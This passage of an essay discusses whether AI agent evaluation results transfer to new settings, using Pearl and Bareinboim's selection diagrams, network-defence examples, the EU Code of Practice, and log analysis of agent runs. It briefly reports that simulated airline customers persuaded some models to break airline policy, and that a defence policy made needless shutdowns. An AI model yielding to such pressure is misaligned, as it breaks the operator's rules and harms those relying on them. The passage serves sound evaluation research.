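An owner without a random sample may still know some ways in which the target differs from the test network. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when such knowledge is enough to transfer an experimental result. In their typical case, researchers have tested a treatment by experiment in one population but can only make observations in another.

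In their first example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. A *selection diagram* records what they believe about the two cities. Leaving aside unmeasured influences, it has three points: age, treatment and outcome. Arrows go from age to treatment, because older people seek treatment more often, and from both age and treatment to outcome. A small square stands for whatever makes the cities differ, and its only arrow points to age. Omitting an arrow from the square to the outcome assumes that people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities. If this is true, the researchers can estimate the effect in New York by averaging the Los Angeles effects for each age group, weighted by New York's mix of ages.

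The same calculation could apply to a defender. Suppose it stops 90 per cent of intrusions on Windows machines and 50 per cent on Linux machines. If 80 per cent of the attacked machines on the range run Windows, it stops 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 per cent overall. If only 30 per cent of the attacked machines on the target run Windows, the prediction is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = 62 per cent. The owner can make this prediction without an attack on the target, but needs to know which machines are likely to be attacked. The calculation also treats each machine separately, although a real intruder moves between them.

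The prediction fails if the agent works less well on the target's Windows machines than on the range's, perhaps because the target's machines use a different logging product. The diagram would then need an arrow from the square to the outcome. The result could still transfer if the experimenters had tested the agent with both logging products, because they could average over the products as well. In general, a result transfers if the experimenters have measured enough variables, none of them affected by the treatment, to account for every way the differences between the networks could affect the outcome.

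Data alone can't always show where the square's arrow belongs. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the researchers have measured language skills instead of age, and average skills differ between the two cities. The Los Angeles result needs no correction if New Yorkers are the same age but learn languages earlier, but it does need one if their skills differ because they are older. Both explanations fit the same observations. In the same way, a target with twice as many alerts as the range might have a more sensitive alarm system or twice as much suspicious activity, and an owner would need to know which before adjusting the agent's score.

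A square marks any mechanism that *might* differ, so someone who knows nothing about the target has to draw one pointing to every variable. No result from the first population can then carry over, which agrees with the impossibility theorems. The more mechanisms an owner has good reason to believe are unchanged, the more of the test result remains usable.

### What official texts ask for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires external validity in tests of advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect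 in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026.

The safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Its glossary, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, defines external validity by whether results can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". According to the glossary, developers may demonstrate this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how diverse it is.

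The definition sets no minimum number of environments and no limit on how large the differences may be, and it doesn't require developers to name the population a result applies to. AISI's list of caveats for Zero Energy is a good example of the documentation that the code describes, but one range offers hardly any diversity. A developer could record every difference between a test network and a real one without knowing whether those differences make the score too high or too low. However, the code also requires developers to match the tools and software that users are likely to give the model, and to keep monitoring it after release, which can produce evidence from real use.

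The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced general-purpose models, which would include those behind many language model agents but not a small policy trained to defend one kind of network. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices from several sciences that could help evaluators meet all three requirements. It presents them as a first compilation, not a settled standard.

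Pearl and Bareinboim observe that the literature on external validity mostly lists threats, meaning things that could go wrong, and seldom states the assumptions under which a result would carry over. Stating an assumption invites criticism, while listing threats looks prudent, so researchers, they write, "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A list of differences between the simulated networks and the new one is much more useful if the evaluator also says which differences they believe don't matter, and why.

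### What scores leave out

Evaluators can sometimes find out which differences matter by reading an agent's logs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, define logs as the full record of a run, including the instructions, the agent's reasoning and actions, and the grading. They argue that scores alone can't show whether a result will hold in real use. An agent may succeed by a shortcut that exists only in the test, or fail because of one obstacle that a real user would remove, but the score shows only a pass or a fail.

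In one test, agents act as customer service staff for an airline. An agent's score is the share of tasks it completes in all five attempts, so an agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time on every task would score only 33 per cent. Researchers examined the logs of 13 models and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as expected answers that contradicted the airline's policy. When they removed those tasks, the average score rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent.

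That was a problem of internal validity. To examine external validity, the researchers looked at 13 of the sound tasks, in which the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same overall score, but customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the policy roughly four times as often. Real customers may push much harder than the simulated ones usually do, so an airline choosing between the two by score would have missed a serious difference. The factor of four is only a rough estimate, because it comes from just 13 tasks and language models judged the conversations.

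In network defence, records of individual actions have already revealed problems that scores did not show, such as the restore penalties in CAGE Challenge 4 and the clean-trained policy's needless shutdowns on the Swedish range. If the next owner knows about the shutdowns, they can check how many false alerts their own network produces.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better test design can't replace log analysis, because even careful evaluators can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find, particularly in long tasks. They also argue that outcomes alone are not enough. A test is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, so it matters whether a success would survive a small change in the setting. Their case is convincing, but log analysis can only uncover behaviour that occurred in the test. If no test network contained a factory controller, the logs can't show how the agent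 would treat one. Kirgis and colleagues themselves call log analysis necessary but not sufficient.

### The condition nobody listed

A list of stated conditions may leave out the one that matters. The Swedish researchers described their network, attackers and users in detail, yet nobody noticed during the evaluation that the attacker's starting machine had no monitoring software. A network owner could check every condition on a sensible list and still have a machine like that, in which case a claim that holds "under the stated conditions" would be technically correct but useless.

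Pearl and Bareinboim accept that their method depends on background knowledge that people may only partly have. They reply that stating the assumptions shows what knowledge is missing and how much the conclusion depends on it. The risk remains if the assumptions are left unstated. An owner who installs an agent because it scored well elsewhere also assumes that every machine has monitoring software, but without stating it, so nobody has had the chance to object. Once somebody discovers the missing condition, they can add it to the list and check whether other networks meet it.

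This is a good argument for stating conditions, but it does little to help the first owner whose network reveals a condition missing from the list. Random sampling gives better protection where it is possible. If one shop in five has an unmonitored machine, a random sample of 30 shops will almost certainly include some of them, so the failure rate will reflect the problem even if the evaluator never thought of it.

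Where sampling isn't possible, an owner can limit the harm by restricting what the agent may do. On the Swedish range, an agent that could only shut down office computers, and at most two of them, would have had a defence cost of no more than 2 × 5 × 120 = 1,200 points per episode, however badly it misread the alerts. The clean-trained policy's defence cost with users present was about ten times that. The limit holds however much the new network differs from the training one, as long as something other than the agent enforces it. But it also restricts how much of an attack the agent can stop, and on a hospital's network, shutting down even two wrong machines could do unacceptable harm.
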